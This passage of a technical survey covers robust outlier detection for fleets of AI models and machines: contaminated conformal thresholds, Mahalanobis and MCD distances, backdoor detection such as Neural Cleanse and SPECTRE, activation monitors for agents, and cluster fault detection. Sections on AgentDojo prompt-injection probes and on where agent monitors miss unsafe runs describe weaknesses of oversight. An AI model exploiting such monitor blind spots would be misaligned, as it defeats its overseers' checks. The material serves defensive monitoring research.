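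The bracket is negative when faulty instances mostly score low. For example, if the score measures excessive token use and the unnoticed faulty runs stopped too early, those runs fill the bottom of the ranking and make healthy runs look more extreme than they should. But even if every faulty reference instance lies below the cut-off, by the lemma the false-alarm rate is at most α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). With 5% contamination and a target of 2%, the rate is at most 2.1%.

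*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and lists two further exceptions. The false-alarm rate may exceed the target if an adversary chooses the contamination, or if the contamination affects the data used to build the score. The second exception does not always cause problems in practice. Bashari and colleagues trained their detectors on separate data with the same share of outliers as the reference set, and the tests were still too cautious.

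Dropping the highest reference scores to remove likely faulty instances can push the false-alarm rate above its target, because some of those scores come from healthy instances. Suppose all 2,500 reference instances are healthy and the operator drops the top 3%. About 3% of healthy new instances will then score above every remaining reference instance and get the smallest possible p-value. With a target of 2%, the actual false-alarm rate is about 4.9%.

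Bashari and colleagues propose *Label-Trim*, in which someone checks the m reference instances with the highest scores and removes only those that turn out to be faulty. The healthy ones stay, which preserves the upper tail of the healthy distribution. Checking only some instances could break exchangeability, so the proof compares the method with a hypothetical version that would also check the new instance if its score were high enough. If m is at most α(n + 1), the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(n₀ + 1), and lower if high-scoring faults remain. For 2,500 scores and a target of 2%, m can be at most 50.

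They tested this on nine datasets. Three are tables of space shuttle readings, credit-card transactions and network connections. The other six use images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, as the healthy data and images from six other collections as outliers. For the image data, each reference set held 3,000 scores, each test set held 950 healthy images and 50 outliers, and each result is an average over 100 random splits. The next table gives recall and the false-alarm rate for a target of 1%, averaged over the six image datasets.

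| Reference set | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used as it is | 21% recall, 0.8% false alarms | 16%, 0.5% | 12%, 0.4% |
| All outliers removed (not feasible in practice) | 25%, 1.0% | 25%, 1.0% | 24%, 0.9% |
| Highest scores dropped without checking | 34%, 1.7% | 44%, 2.7% | 50%, 3.6% |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 25%, 1.0% | 24%, 1.0% | 22%, 0.8% |
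| 50 random scores, outliers removed | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

At 5% contamination, fifty labels raise recall from 12% to 22%, almost as high as with a perfectly clean set. Using the fifty labels on a random sample achieves nothing, because the smallest p-value from 50 scores is 1/51, above 1%. Dropping scores without checking them seems to give the best recall mostly because it loosens the threshold. At 5% contamination, a clean reference set with a 3% target reaches 46% recall with 3.0% false alarms, close to the 50% and 3.6% in the table for dropping scores unchecked.

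Cleaning matters most when the target false-alarm rate is below the contamination rate. With a 3% target and 1% contamination, even removing every outlier raises recall by only about 6% in relative terms. The pattern was the same on the three tabular datasets. On the shuttle data, with 3% contamination and a 2% target, 40 to 50 labels brought recall almost to the level of a clean set. In the image experiments with a 1% target, false alarms stayed at or below the target even with 50 labels, which is more than the theorem's limit of 30.

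None of the nine datasets comes from a fleet of AI systems, where labelling an instance means testing it thoroughly. If a faulty instance passes, as Amazon's slow machines did, it stays in the reference set and the threshold remains too cautious. A healthy instance that fails by mistake is removed from the set, which has the same effect as careless trimming. Bashari and colleagues leave open how to combine a small clean set with a large contaminated one. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) addresses this case by trimming the large set with a model and treating the remainder as synthetic data, but notes that the trimmed set alone doesn't guarantee the intended error rate.

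### Thresholds that do not transfer

A clean reference set doesn't help if the instances under test come from a different distribution. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) examined this for activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations and predict unwanted behaviour. One experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in a tool's output to take over an agent. The probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the hidden instructions. Each test case had ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case.

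Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest score among 100 reference cases, which gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 8.9%. On new cases, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75, or 18.7%. If the reference and new cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The false-alarm rate was 20.0% both for a monitor that combined activations with text features and for one that used only the visible text and other metadata, so the problem was not specific to activations.

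The thresholds held in two other tests. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the actual rate was 2.0% for a probe that detects high-stakes inputs and 8.7% for one that predicts refusals. Gao doesn't claim that activation monitors fail in general, and the AgentDojo test covered one attack on one 7-billion-parameter model.

A probe can also rank attempts well and still miss the unsafe ones at a usable threshold. Another AgentDojo probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that it scored a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. This can happen because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

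Gao also calculates how many independent healthy cases an operator needs to set any threshold with confidence. If the threshold is the highest of m reference scores, its true false-alarm rate exceeds α only when all m scores fall below the top α of the distribution, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping that probability below 5% requires 59 cases for a 5% false-alarm rate and 29 for 10%. A conformal p-value of 5% requires just 19 reference scores, because its guarantee holds only on average. In a test with web-browsing agents, Gao had 23 independent cases, and the procedure did not set a threshold.

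These counts are of independent cases, not records. Ten attempts at one task are one case, and counting them as ten makes the reference set look larger than it is. False alarms also accumulate within a case. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one. If the attempts are dependent, that chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator who sets an agent's alarm threshold per step may therefore see far more false alarms per run than intended.

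A single threshold can also produce a much higher false-alarm rate on one workload than on another. At the 5% setting on AgentDojo, the text-based monitor's overall false-alarm rate was 2.7%, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in the Slack messaging environment, where the rate was 14.3%. Setting a separate threshold for each workload would address this, but each threshold would need its own 59 independent healthy cases, and several AgentDojo environments had too few.

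## Activation statistics: finding outliers in many dimensions

The rules so far test one number at a time. Activations are vectors with thousands of entries, and a fault can change how the entries relate to one another while every entry stays in its usual range. Detecting such a fault requires measuring distance in many dimensions, and estimating that distance well requires far more instances than most fleets have.

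### One vector per instance

A layer's activation vector h has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and 8,192 in the 70-billion version. The simplest way to summarize a replica is to average h at one fixed layer over all its tokens in the window. Each replica of the 8-billion version is then a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and a fleet of 200 replicas gives 200 points.

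Averaging reduces noise but hides brief events. If an entry shifts by ten standard deviations on one token in 1,000, its average moves by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is also the typical noise in an average of 10,000 independent tokens. One bad step can decide the outcome of an agent run, so it is better to keep one vector per step, compute a distance for each and use the largest distance.

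### The Mahalanobis distance

Suppose two entries each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across healthy replicas, with a correlation of 0.95, perhaps because both respond to the amount of code in the traffic. Replica A is at (1.5, 1.5) and replica B is at (1.5, −1.5). Each replica is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on both entries, so a rule that checks the entries separately passes both replicas.

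B is nevertheless very unusual. In healthy replicas, the difference between the two entries has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.05) = 0.32. B's difference is 3, or 9.5 standard deviations, while A's is 0.

The *Mahalanobis distance* D takes such relationships into account. It uses the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each entry and the covariance of each pair:

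D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

D is also the largest z-score that x has on any weighted sum of its entries. It is 1.5 for A and 9.5 for B. In normally distributed data with two dimensions, only 2.5% of healthy instances have a D above 2.72.

If the operator computes μ and Σ from a fleet that includes the judged instance, D has the same ceiling as an ordinary z-score. Every weighted sum of entries is a one-dimensional statistic, and its z-score can't exceed (n − 1)/√n. Therefore

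D² ≤ (n − 1)²/n

*Bounds for the largest Mahalanobis distance* derives this kind of limit by extending the one-dimensional result and shows that data can attain it. Equal faults still mask each other. If two of twelve replicas had B's fault, neither could have a distance above 2.14, so a cut-off of 2.72 would miss both.

*Appropriate critical values when testing for a single multivariate outlier* corrects an earlier recommendation for the cut-off. Its example has ten patients and five laboratory measurements, so D² cannot exceed 8.1. At the 5% level for a single patient, the earlier formula gives a cut-off of 45.5, which no patient could reach, while the corrected formula gives 7.2.

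The ceiling on D² doesn't rise with the number of dimensions p, but the typical distance of a healthy instance does. The average D² over the fleet is always p(n − 1)/n. With 100 instances, the ceiling is 98.01, and the average is 1.98 in two dimensions, 49.5 in fifty and 98.01 in ninety-nine. In the last case the average equals the maximum, so every instance has the same distance, however bad its fault.

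### The minimum covariance determinant

When there are many more instances than dimensions, the operator can replace the mean and covariance with robust estimates. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) describes a widely used method, the *minimum covariance determinant* (MCD). MCD looks for the h instances, at least half of the fleet, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is proportional to the squared volume of the ellipsoid that the matrix describes, so these instances form the tightest cloud. Their mean and rescaled covariance become the baseline for the whole fleet.

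A fleet of 100 has about 10²⁹ subsets of 50, too many to check. The usual algorithm, FastMCD, searches as follows:

1. Draw p + 1 instances at random and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Measure the distance of every instance in the fleet from that mean, using that covariance.
3. Keep the h closest instances and recompute the mean and covariance from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The determinant can never rise, so the process settles after a few rounds.
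5. Start again from other random draws and keep the solution with the smallest determinant.

The algorithm starts with few instances because a small draw is more likely to contain no faulty ones. It may still miss the best subset, so it needs many starts. A final step recomputes the mean and covariance from all instances within a cut-off distance. This recovers much of the precision lost by using only half the data. In two dimensions, the efficiency of the variance estimates rises from 6% to 45.5%.

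Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw apply the method to 59 Italian wines of one type. On two constituents, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance shows three mild outliers, while the robust distance shows eight. The outliers had created a correlation between the two constituents, which is −0.37 in the ordinary estimate and 0.10 in the robust one. On all 13 constituents, seven wines stand out clearly by the robust distance and none by the ordinary one. This result is less reliable than the one for two constituents, because 59 wines is slightly fewer than the 65 (five per dimension) that Hubert et al. recommend.

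### A few hundred instances in thousands of dimensions

That recommendation rules out the MCD for raw activations. Activation vectors with 4,096 entries would need more than 20,480 instances to meet it, and the MCD can't run at all with fewer than about 8,200. Their covariance matrix contains 8.4 million distinct numbers.

The method fails because there are far fewer points than dimensions. Any two points lie on a line, any three lie on a plane, and any 100 lie in a flat space of at most 99 dimensions, which has no volume in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The covariance matrix of every subset of 100 instances therefore has a determinant of zero. The search for the smallest determinant can't distinguish between subsets that are all tied at zero, and the distance formula can't be computed because it requires the inverse of Σ, which doesn't exist.

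Problems appear before the fleet gets that small. The MCD's breakdown point is about (n − p)/(2n). In a fleet of 200, it is nearly 50% with two dimensions but only 25% with 100. A starting draw with no faulty instances also becomes much harder to find. If 20% of a large fleet is faulty, a random draw of three instances, used for two dimensions, is clean 51% of the time, while a draw of 101, used for 100 dimensions, is clean about once in six billion attempts. Computing time also grows with the cube of the dimension. *Random Subspace Learning Approach to High-Dimensional Outliers Detection* (2015) describes the MCD as impractical at around 500 dimensions.

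A better estimator of the same type would not help. The MCD is *affine equivariant*, which means that its estimates change consistently if the operator rescales, rotates or shears the data. *Generalized implementation of invariant coordinate selection with positive semi-definite scatter matrices* (2024) cites David Tyler's result for data in general position where the number of instances is at most one more than the number of dimensions. For such data, every affine equivariant estimate of the covariance that does not depend on the order of the instances is proportional to the ordinary covariance matrix.

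Three replicas in a plane form a triangle, and some combination of stretching and shearing turns any triangle into an equilateral one, in which no corner differs from the others. A method whose results don't change under stretching and shearing therefore can't single out a replica, even one that lies very far from the other two. The same holds for 200 replicas in 4,096 dimensions. To detect anything, the operator has to give up this property and decide in advance which directions or units matter.

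### Four substitutes

**Per-coordinate scaling** uses the variances and ignores the covariances. The operator computes a z-score or robust z-score for each entry and combines them, usually by taking their root mean square. The method estimates only a centre and a spread for each entry, so a few dozen instances can be enough. It misses replica B, which scores 1.5, the same as A.

The combined score can also miss a large fault in a few entries. With 4,096 independent entries, the average square in a healthy instance is about 1, give or take 0.022. One entry at ten standard deviations raises that average by 0.024, barely more than the normal variation. Shifting every entry by 0.3 standard deviations raises it by 0.09, which is much easier to detect. Using the largest z-score instead would catch the single extreme entry but miss the small shift. Real activations are correlated, so the average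 square varies more than it would with independent entries, and a small common shift is harder to detect.

**Projection** reduces the vectors to a few directions, usually those along which the instances vary most, and applies the MCD to the reduced data. It misses any fault outside the chosen directions. If the operator chooses the directions with ordinary principal component analysis, faulty instances can also influence the choice. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw describe a robust version, ROBPCA, which prevents this but still discards the other directions.

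**Regularised covariance** mixes the covariance of the chosen subset with a fixed target matrix T:

ρT + (1 − ρ) Cov(subset)

The mixture always has an inverse. According to Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, an MCD built on it performs well in simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions. But 100 instances vary in at most 99 directions. In the other 3,997 directions of a 4,096-dimensional space, the mixture is ρT, so the operator's choice of target, not the data, determines what distance counts as unusual. The method therefore misses faults that are large compared with the healthy fleet's variation but small compared with the variation the target assumes.

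The **spatial median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all instances. At that point, the unit vectors pointing towards the instances sum to zero. Each instance contributes one unit vector regardless of its distance, so a faulty minority can't move the median arbitrarily far. The calculation works in any number of dimensions.

The spatial median doesn't measure how widely instances vary around it. If the operator flags the instances farthest from the median, the directions in which healthy instances vary most will largely determine which ones are flagged. Suppose healthy instances have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. An instance 8 units from the centre in the narrow direction is clearly faulty, but it is closer to the centre than a healthy instance 15 units away in the wide direction. The related spatial-sign covariance does estimate spread, but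 *Robust and Resistant Regularized Covariance Matrices* (2023) notes that it weights each observation by its Euclidean distance from the centre, regardless of the shape of the cloud.

### Bad entries scattered over many instances

The breakdown points above count an instance as either good or bad. Sometimes only a few entries are bad, and they are different ones in different instances. If each of d entries is bad with probability ε, independently of the others, the share of instances with at least one bad entry is

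1 − (1 − ε)^d

| Bad entries | 14 dimensions | 70 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 98% |
| 1% | 13% | 51% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 51% | 97% | almost 100% |

The MCD works only if at least half of the instances have no bad entries. With 4,096 dimensions, this condition fails once more than about one entry in 5,900 is bad. Discarding whole instances also loses thousands of good entries for each bad one.

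*Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) shows that the problem affects every estimate of the centre that rotates with the data, including the spatial median. When bad values can occur in any cell of the table, the breakdown point of such an estimate in d dimensions is at most about 1/d, or one bad value per column if there are fewer instances than dimensions.

To see why, suppose we have 200 instances, each with a vector of 4,096 entries, and we change one entry in each vector so that its entries add up to the same enormous total. We change a different entry each time, so no column has more than one bad value out of 200. Yet all 200 points now lie on a distant plane, the set of vectors with that total. The spatial median of points on a plane is also on the plane, so it has moved just as far, while the median of each column has hardly moved.

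*Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) recommends such column-by-column estimates as protection against scattered bad values, but concludes that it is hard to find a high-dimensional estimator that is robust against every kind of outlier. Column medians are not enough to detect replica B's unusual combination of ordinary values.

One compromise is to predict each value from the others in its row and flag it if the prediction is far off. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw illustrate this with data on 297 cars. One car has an acceleration time of zero seconds, which any check of that column would catch. Another has a width that is normal for cars in general but too small for a car with its top speed and acceleration, so it can be caught only by predicting it from the other values. Newer methods combine the flagging and the estimation. Most of those that estimate a full covariance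 matrix are practical only up to about 20 dimensions, although cellwise versions of principal component analysis can handle more dimensions than instances.

Scattered errors are more likely in a vector that combines many separate hardware counters than in activations. A broken temperature sensor spoils one entry, but a corrupted activation feeds into the next layer's calculations, where it can affect every entry and so make the whole instance bad.

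### Backdoors as outliers

Researchers came to apply robust statistics to neural networks partly through the search for backdoors. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model, so that a trigger, such as a small sticker in a photograph, makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. The methods below make the same comparisons, but between the labels or training examples of one model instead of the instances of a fleet.

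Bolun Wang and colleagues' *Neural Cleanse* (2019) compares the labels that an image classifier can assign. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to any image. A label with a backdoor needs an unusually small change, because the backdoor's trigger already works as such a change. The method uses the median and the MAD to compute a robust z-score for the size of each change, and flags labels that score below −2. That is a loose cut-off for a classifier with ten labels. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations, the cut-off had to be 3.41 to keep false flags to 10% of clean samples of ten values, although they counted deviations in both directions.

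*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) looks for poisoned examples among the training examples that share a label. The method takes the model's internal representation of each example, subtracts the mean and finds the direction of greatest variance. It then removes the examples that lie farthest out along that direction and retrains the model. It uses an ordinary mean and covariance, and relies on the poisoned examples distorting them enough that the direction of greatest variance points toward the poison.

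The method fails when healthy examples vary more in some direction other than the one that separates them from the poisoned examples. Suppose healthy examples have a standard deviation of 10 in direction 1 and 1 in direction 2, and 2% of all examples are poisoned and lie 8 units from the healthy mean in direction 2. The poisoned examples raise the variance in direction 2 from 1 to 2.25, still far below the 100 in direction 1, so the method checks direction 1 instead of direction 2.

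Rescaling each direction by its standard deviation in the contaminated data makes both variances exactly 1, so the poison no longer stands out. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with robust methods and rescales with those. In the example, direction 1 then has a variance of 1 and direction 2 still has 2.25, so the direction containing the poison stands out. SPECTRE first reduces the representations to a limited number of directions, so like any other projection, it can miss poison outside them.

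### Distances for agents since 2025

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar distances to agents. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) combines an agent system's metrics into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost. Its monitor tracks each score separately and also computes a Mahalanobis distance from a running mean and covariance. In ten simulated runs per test, the monitor took 5.6 seconds to detect an agent drifting from its goal, with a false alarm rate of 0.9%. Fixed limits took 12.3 seconds, with a rate of 4.5%, and the Mahalanobis distance alone took 10.1 seconds, with a rate of 3.1%.

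This evidence is weak because a single author tested his own method on anomalies he injected himself. The running estimates are also not robust, and a persistent fault will gradually become part of the baseline. With only five scores, a robust covariance would have been feasible.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, use the activations themselves to look for silent failures, in which an agent misses its goal without any error or crash. Their main test uses Llama 3.1 8B as a customer-service agent for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. In the benchmark, τ-bench, success depends on the final state of a database, not on the conversation. Most failures are omissions, where the agent stops early and often hands the customer to a human with a polite message.

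At each step t, the monitor reads the final layer's vector just before the agent acts and computes

z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖ / √d

This is per-coordinate scaling, with the z-scores of the d entries combined by taking their root mean square. The run's score is its largest z_t. The baseline is trusted because the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each entry come only from successful runs. When the monitor scores a successful run, it leaves that run out of the baseline.

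The test set has 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif report results as AUROC. Each failed run is paired with each successful one, and the AUROC here is the share of pairs in which the failed run scores higher. For example, if three failed runs score 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9 and two successful ones score 1.0 and 0.8, the failed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

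| Score | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 |
| Distance between text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 |

The activation distance beats both transcript length and text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of the agent's messages), with p-values below 0.001. Its lead over a count of steps is smaller, and the study's planned tests did not cover that comparison. The scoring rule may favour longer runs, because more steps give more chances of a high maximum. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of each score that transcript length could predict, the activation distance's performance fell to 0.679.

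The weak result for text depends on the set-up. In another comparison, the score for text embeddings fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer, while the score for activation distance rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810.

Many of the failures included a tool error, which ordinary telemetry would reveal. A smaller test pooled runs from several versions of the experiment and kept only the 73 failures and 62 successes without any tool error. On these runs, the activation distance scored 0.624, with an interval of 0.523 to 0.720, and the text embeddings scored 0.582. The activations therefore contain some information about failures that leave no visible sign, but they put more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Naagarajan and Streif consider this the result to report for such failures.

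The study also gives a reason to be careful with projection, since the difference between failed and successful runs lay mostly outside the main directions of variation in the trusted runs. A detector that used only the top direction did worse than one that used the full distance on four of five datasets.

### Why the baseline had to be trusted

Of the 660 runs, 596 failed, or about 90%. A peer baseline without labels would have taken its centre and spread mostly from failed runs, so the successful runs would have looked unusual. Switching from the mean to the median would have made no difference, because most runs had failed.

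In an appendix, Naagarajan and Streif tested milder contamination by adding failed runs to the trusted baseline. They used a smaller set of 165 runs, 21 of which succeeded.

| Failed runs in the baseline | 0% | 4.5% | 8.7% | 19.2% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation distance | 0.842 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.848 | 0.849 |
| Text embeddings | 0.857 | 0.852 | 0.844 | 0.816 | 0.753 |

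Surprisingly, the mean and standard deviation still work when 30% of the baseline runs are failures. Naagarajan and Streif explain that the activation baseline is computed from steps, and most steps in a failed run look normal until the agent gives up. A baseline with 30% failed runs may therefore contain only a few percent abnormal steps. The text baseline uses one vector per run, so every failed run affects it fully.

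The test is small, since 30% contamination means nine failed runs added to 21 successful ones. The AUROCs are also too high, because the monitor scored the successful runs against a baseline that included them. Leaving each successful run out of the baseline when scoring it lowers the AUROC at zero contamination from 0.842 to 0.781.

A more important limitation is that AUROC measures only the order of the scores. If contamination inflates σ and shrinks every score by the same factor, neither the order nor the AUROC changes. But an operator needs a threshold, and the study's monitor sets it at the level that 10% of the trusted runs exceed. Suppose the contaminated baseline has 30 runs, and its nine failed runs all score higher than its 21 successful ones. Three runs must exceed the threshold, so it is set at the fourth-highest score, which belongs to a failed run. A new failed run of the same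 kind then triggers an alarm only if it ranks among the top four of the ten failed runs, which happens 40% of the time. With a clean baseline, the monitor would catch every such run, yet the AUROC would be 1 with either baseline.

Most alarms are false when failures are rare, even with a clean baseline. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that a detector combining activations, text and tool errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, has a precision of 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% of runs fail. They recommend using the scores to decide which runs a person should review first.

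## What counts as a peer: evidence from production clusters

A *peer group* for a given statistic is a set of instances whose values should agree if all of them are healthy. Two replicas with different customers may be peers for GPU temperature but not for refusal rate. If the group is wrong, a better estimate of the centre or the spread doesn't help, because the rule then measures differences in work or hardware.

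An operator can test a proposed peer group on a period in which thorough checks found no faults. If the members differ only by noise, the correlation between their values in one window and their values in the next is close to zero. A correlation of 0.6 would mean that about 60% of the variance comes from lasting differences, such as a machine being in a hot corner of the room.

Machines that train one model together nearly meet the definition. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster in which 60 machines ran the same training job. For ten GPU failures, Lablup used the driver's error codes to identify the failed machine and the time, and compared that machine with the other 59. In one failure, the machine's processor interrupts fell from about 300,000 per half-minute to between 70,000 and 100,000, while its peers' rates stayed steady.

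No single metric stood out in all ten failures, and the best metric differed even between two similar failures of the same machine. Lablup searched about 305 metrics, and if these were normally distributed, a healthy machine would have an average of about 0.8 metrics more than three standard deviations from the mean at any moment. A modest deviation at the time of a failure is therefore weak evidence, though the drop in interrupts was large.

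Even within one job, machines can have unequal work. Lablup cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which slow workers affected 42.5% of training jobs. The main causes were uneven pipeline stages (blocks of the model's layers placed on different machines) and pauses for memory clean-up, rather than faulty hardware. A rule that compared step times across all machines would flag the healthy machines in the longest stage. Wang's stricter definition avoids this by counting only ranks with the same part of the model as peers, but it can leave peer groups of only six.

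### Adjusting for hardware, traffic and tasks

*Stratifying* means dividing the fleet into groups with the same hardware and the same kind of work, and comparing machines only within each group. However, small groups lose their healthy majority more easily. Suppose an operator divides 60 machines by three chip types and five pipeline stages, which gives 15 groups of four. Two faulty machines are enough to corrupt the median of a group of four, compared with 30 in the undivided fleet. If each machine has a 5% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that at least one group has two or more faulty machines is 19%.

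When traffic is unequal across replicas, the operator can stratify the requests instead of the replicas. In this invented example, replicas A and B are healthy, and replica C refuses four times as many ordinary prompts as it should.

| Replica | Ordinary prompts | Risky prompts | Raw refusal rate | Rate at the fleet's mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900, 1% refused | 100, 20% refused | 2.9% | 4.8% |
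| B | 600, 1% refused | 400, 20% refused | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| C | 900, 4% refused | 100, 20% refused | 5.6% | 7.2% |

The last column weights each replica's two refusal rates by the fleet's overall mix of 80% ordinary and 20% risky requests. With this weighting, A and B have matching rates and C stands out, whereas the raw rates make B look faulty and C look ordinary.

When the workload varies continuously, the operator can *regress it out* by fitting a line that predicts the statistic from the workload, subtracting the prediction and comparing the remainders. Suppose six replicas receive prompts that average 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 6,000 tokens. A healthy replica takes 0.5 seconds plus 0.2 seconds per 1,000 tokens, so healthy times run from 0.7 to 1.7 seconds. The replica with the shortest prompts is faulty and takes 1.6 seconds instead of 0.7, so its raw time still falls within the healthy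 range.

The faulty replica can distort the fitted line just as it can distort a mean. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of 0.07 instead of 0.2, which puts the faulty replica 0.43 seconds above the line and a healthy one 0.34 seconds below it. The *Theil–Sen estimate* takes the slope between every pair of replicas and uses the median of those slopes. Here ten of the fifteen slopes are 0.2, so the median is 0.2. With the median remainder as the intercept, the faulty replica is 0.9 seconds above the line and the others are on it. The estimate has a breakdown point of about 29%. Fitting the line on earlier data from replicas known to be good avoids the problem, as long as the relationship hasn't changed.

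Both adjustments can hide a fault if the operator adjusts for something the fault affects. Overheating lowers a GPU's clock speed, which reduces its power draw. After an adjustment for clock speed, the overheated GPU's power draw looks normal. The same adjustment would help reveal Amazon's machines that drew too little power at a normal clock speed. The safest quantities to adjust for are those fixed before the instance does any work, such as the chip type, the prompt or the assigned task.

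Agent runs on different tasks are hard to adjust in this way, because no short list of variables describes a task. The operator can instead compare runs of the same task, or give every agent the same few test tasks each day. Identical inputs make the agents much better peers, but the test reveals only faults that those inputs trigger.

### Minder: comparing the machines in one job

*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ByteDance had run for over a year on training jobs, the largest of which used more than 1,500 machines. The peer group is all the machines in one job. They have the same kinds of GPU and network card, and the training software spreads the work so evenly that their metrics rise and fall together from second to second. Normal levels differ between jobs, so the team compared machines within a job instead of training a classifier on labelled examples.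 For example, a GPU temperature of 70 °C is abnormal in a job where the clocks run at 1,350 MHz but normal in one where they run at 1,800 MHz.

Minder checks one metric at a time:

1. It samples the metric every second on each machine, rescales it and cuts it into short windows, for example of eight samples.
2. A small neural network trained on that metric compresses and reconstructs each window, which removes much of the noise.
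3. It calculates the distance between the denoised windows of every pair of machines, and adds up each machine's distances to all the others.
4. It converts these sums to a normalised score, because they grow with the number of machines. The machine with the highest score becomes a candidate if the score exceeds a threshold.
5. It raises an alert if the same machine remains the candidate for four minutes. Otherwise it moves on to the next metric.

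The sum of distances works because it is much larger for a faulty machine than for a healthy one. In a job of 600 machines where one faulty machine lies a distance D from 599 identical healthy ones, the faulty machine's distances add up to 599D, while each healthy machine's add up to D.

Deng and colleagues keep the metrics separate because different faults affect different metrics. When a machine's internal PCIe link slowed down, the rate of network pause packets was abnormal in every case and processor usage in none. With memory errors, processor usage was abnormal in 80% of cases and the pause packet rate in 9%. Recall fell when they combined all the metrics in one distance or one model.

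Minder's evaluation used 150 faults collected over nine months, with the first three months for training the neural networks and the rest for testing. Minder had a precision of 0.904 and a recall of 0.883. A baseline without the neural network, which described each window by its mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis and compared windows by Mahalanobis distance, had a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.767. Replacing Minder's distance measure with two others changed the results little, while removing the neural network lowered recall, so most of the advantage probably comes from the network's denoising.

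The test set includes only faults where engineers could confirm the faulty machine by hand. Faults that left too little evidence for engineers may also be harder for Minder to detect, so its recall on all faults could be lower.

The 3.6-second reaction time that Deng and colleagues report is how long one check takes to run. An alert comes roughly four to twelve minutes after a fault begins, because the fault must last four minutes and Minder checks each job about every eight minutes. That is still much faster than manual diagnosis, which took more than half an hour on average and sometimes days.

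### One faulty machine, and then thirty-two

In ByteDance's clusters, 99% of faults affected a single machine. One faulty machine in 600 is 0.17% contamination, which hardly moves the mean or standard deviation. Minder's results therefore provide little evidence about masking, whichever kind of score it uses. The paper gives no formula for the normalised score, but Minder does use an ordinary z-score, based on the mean and standard deviation of all machines, to decide which metrics to check first.

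If the normalised score is also an ordinary z-score, the ceilings derived earlier apply. A single faulty machine could then score at most 24.5 in a job of 600 machines and 1.5 in a job of four, the smallest in the data, so one threshold is unlikely to suit both.

Minder failed when many machines went down together. In one kind of incident, a network switch rebooted and took 32 of 600 machines offline, and Minder could hardly distinguish them from the rest. Deng and colleagues call this share of faulty machines relatively high, but they attribute the failure to how fast the fault spread. The 32 machines belonged to as many as 256 groups that exchange results during training, so the disturbance reached the other machines within a few steps. Each exchange takes less than a tenth of a second, but Minder samples only once a second.

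The arithmetic is compatible with their explanation. If 32 of 600 machines are equally faulty, their ordinary z-scores cannot exceed 4.2, so a threshold of 3 would still flag them but a threshold of 5 would not. The persistence rule may also have hindered detection, because it requires the same machine to have the highest score in consecutive windows. With 32 machines in the same condition, a different one could have the highest score each time.

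A slower fault on one machine had already spread in a similar way. A PCIe link in a job of 128 machines slowed from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second, and soon network throughput on all the machines fell from 6.5 to 4.9. The faulty machine could be identified by its rate of pause packets, which surged on that machine alone. Comparing throughput would not have identified it, because its peers had slowed down too. A statistic is useful for peer comparison if a fault changes it sooner, or by more, on the faulty machine than on its peers.

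Deng and colleagues then ran a test with four machines, slowing one PCIe link on each of two machines and sampling every millisecond. Minder found both affected network cards. Half of the machines were faulty, but the instances being compared were now network cards, and each machine normally has several. The experiment supports the explanation about sampling speed, but it doesn't test what happens when half of the compared instances are faulty.

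### What a persistence rule filters out

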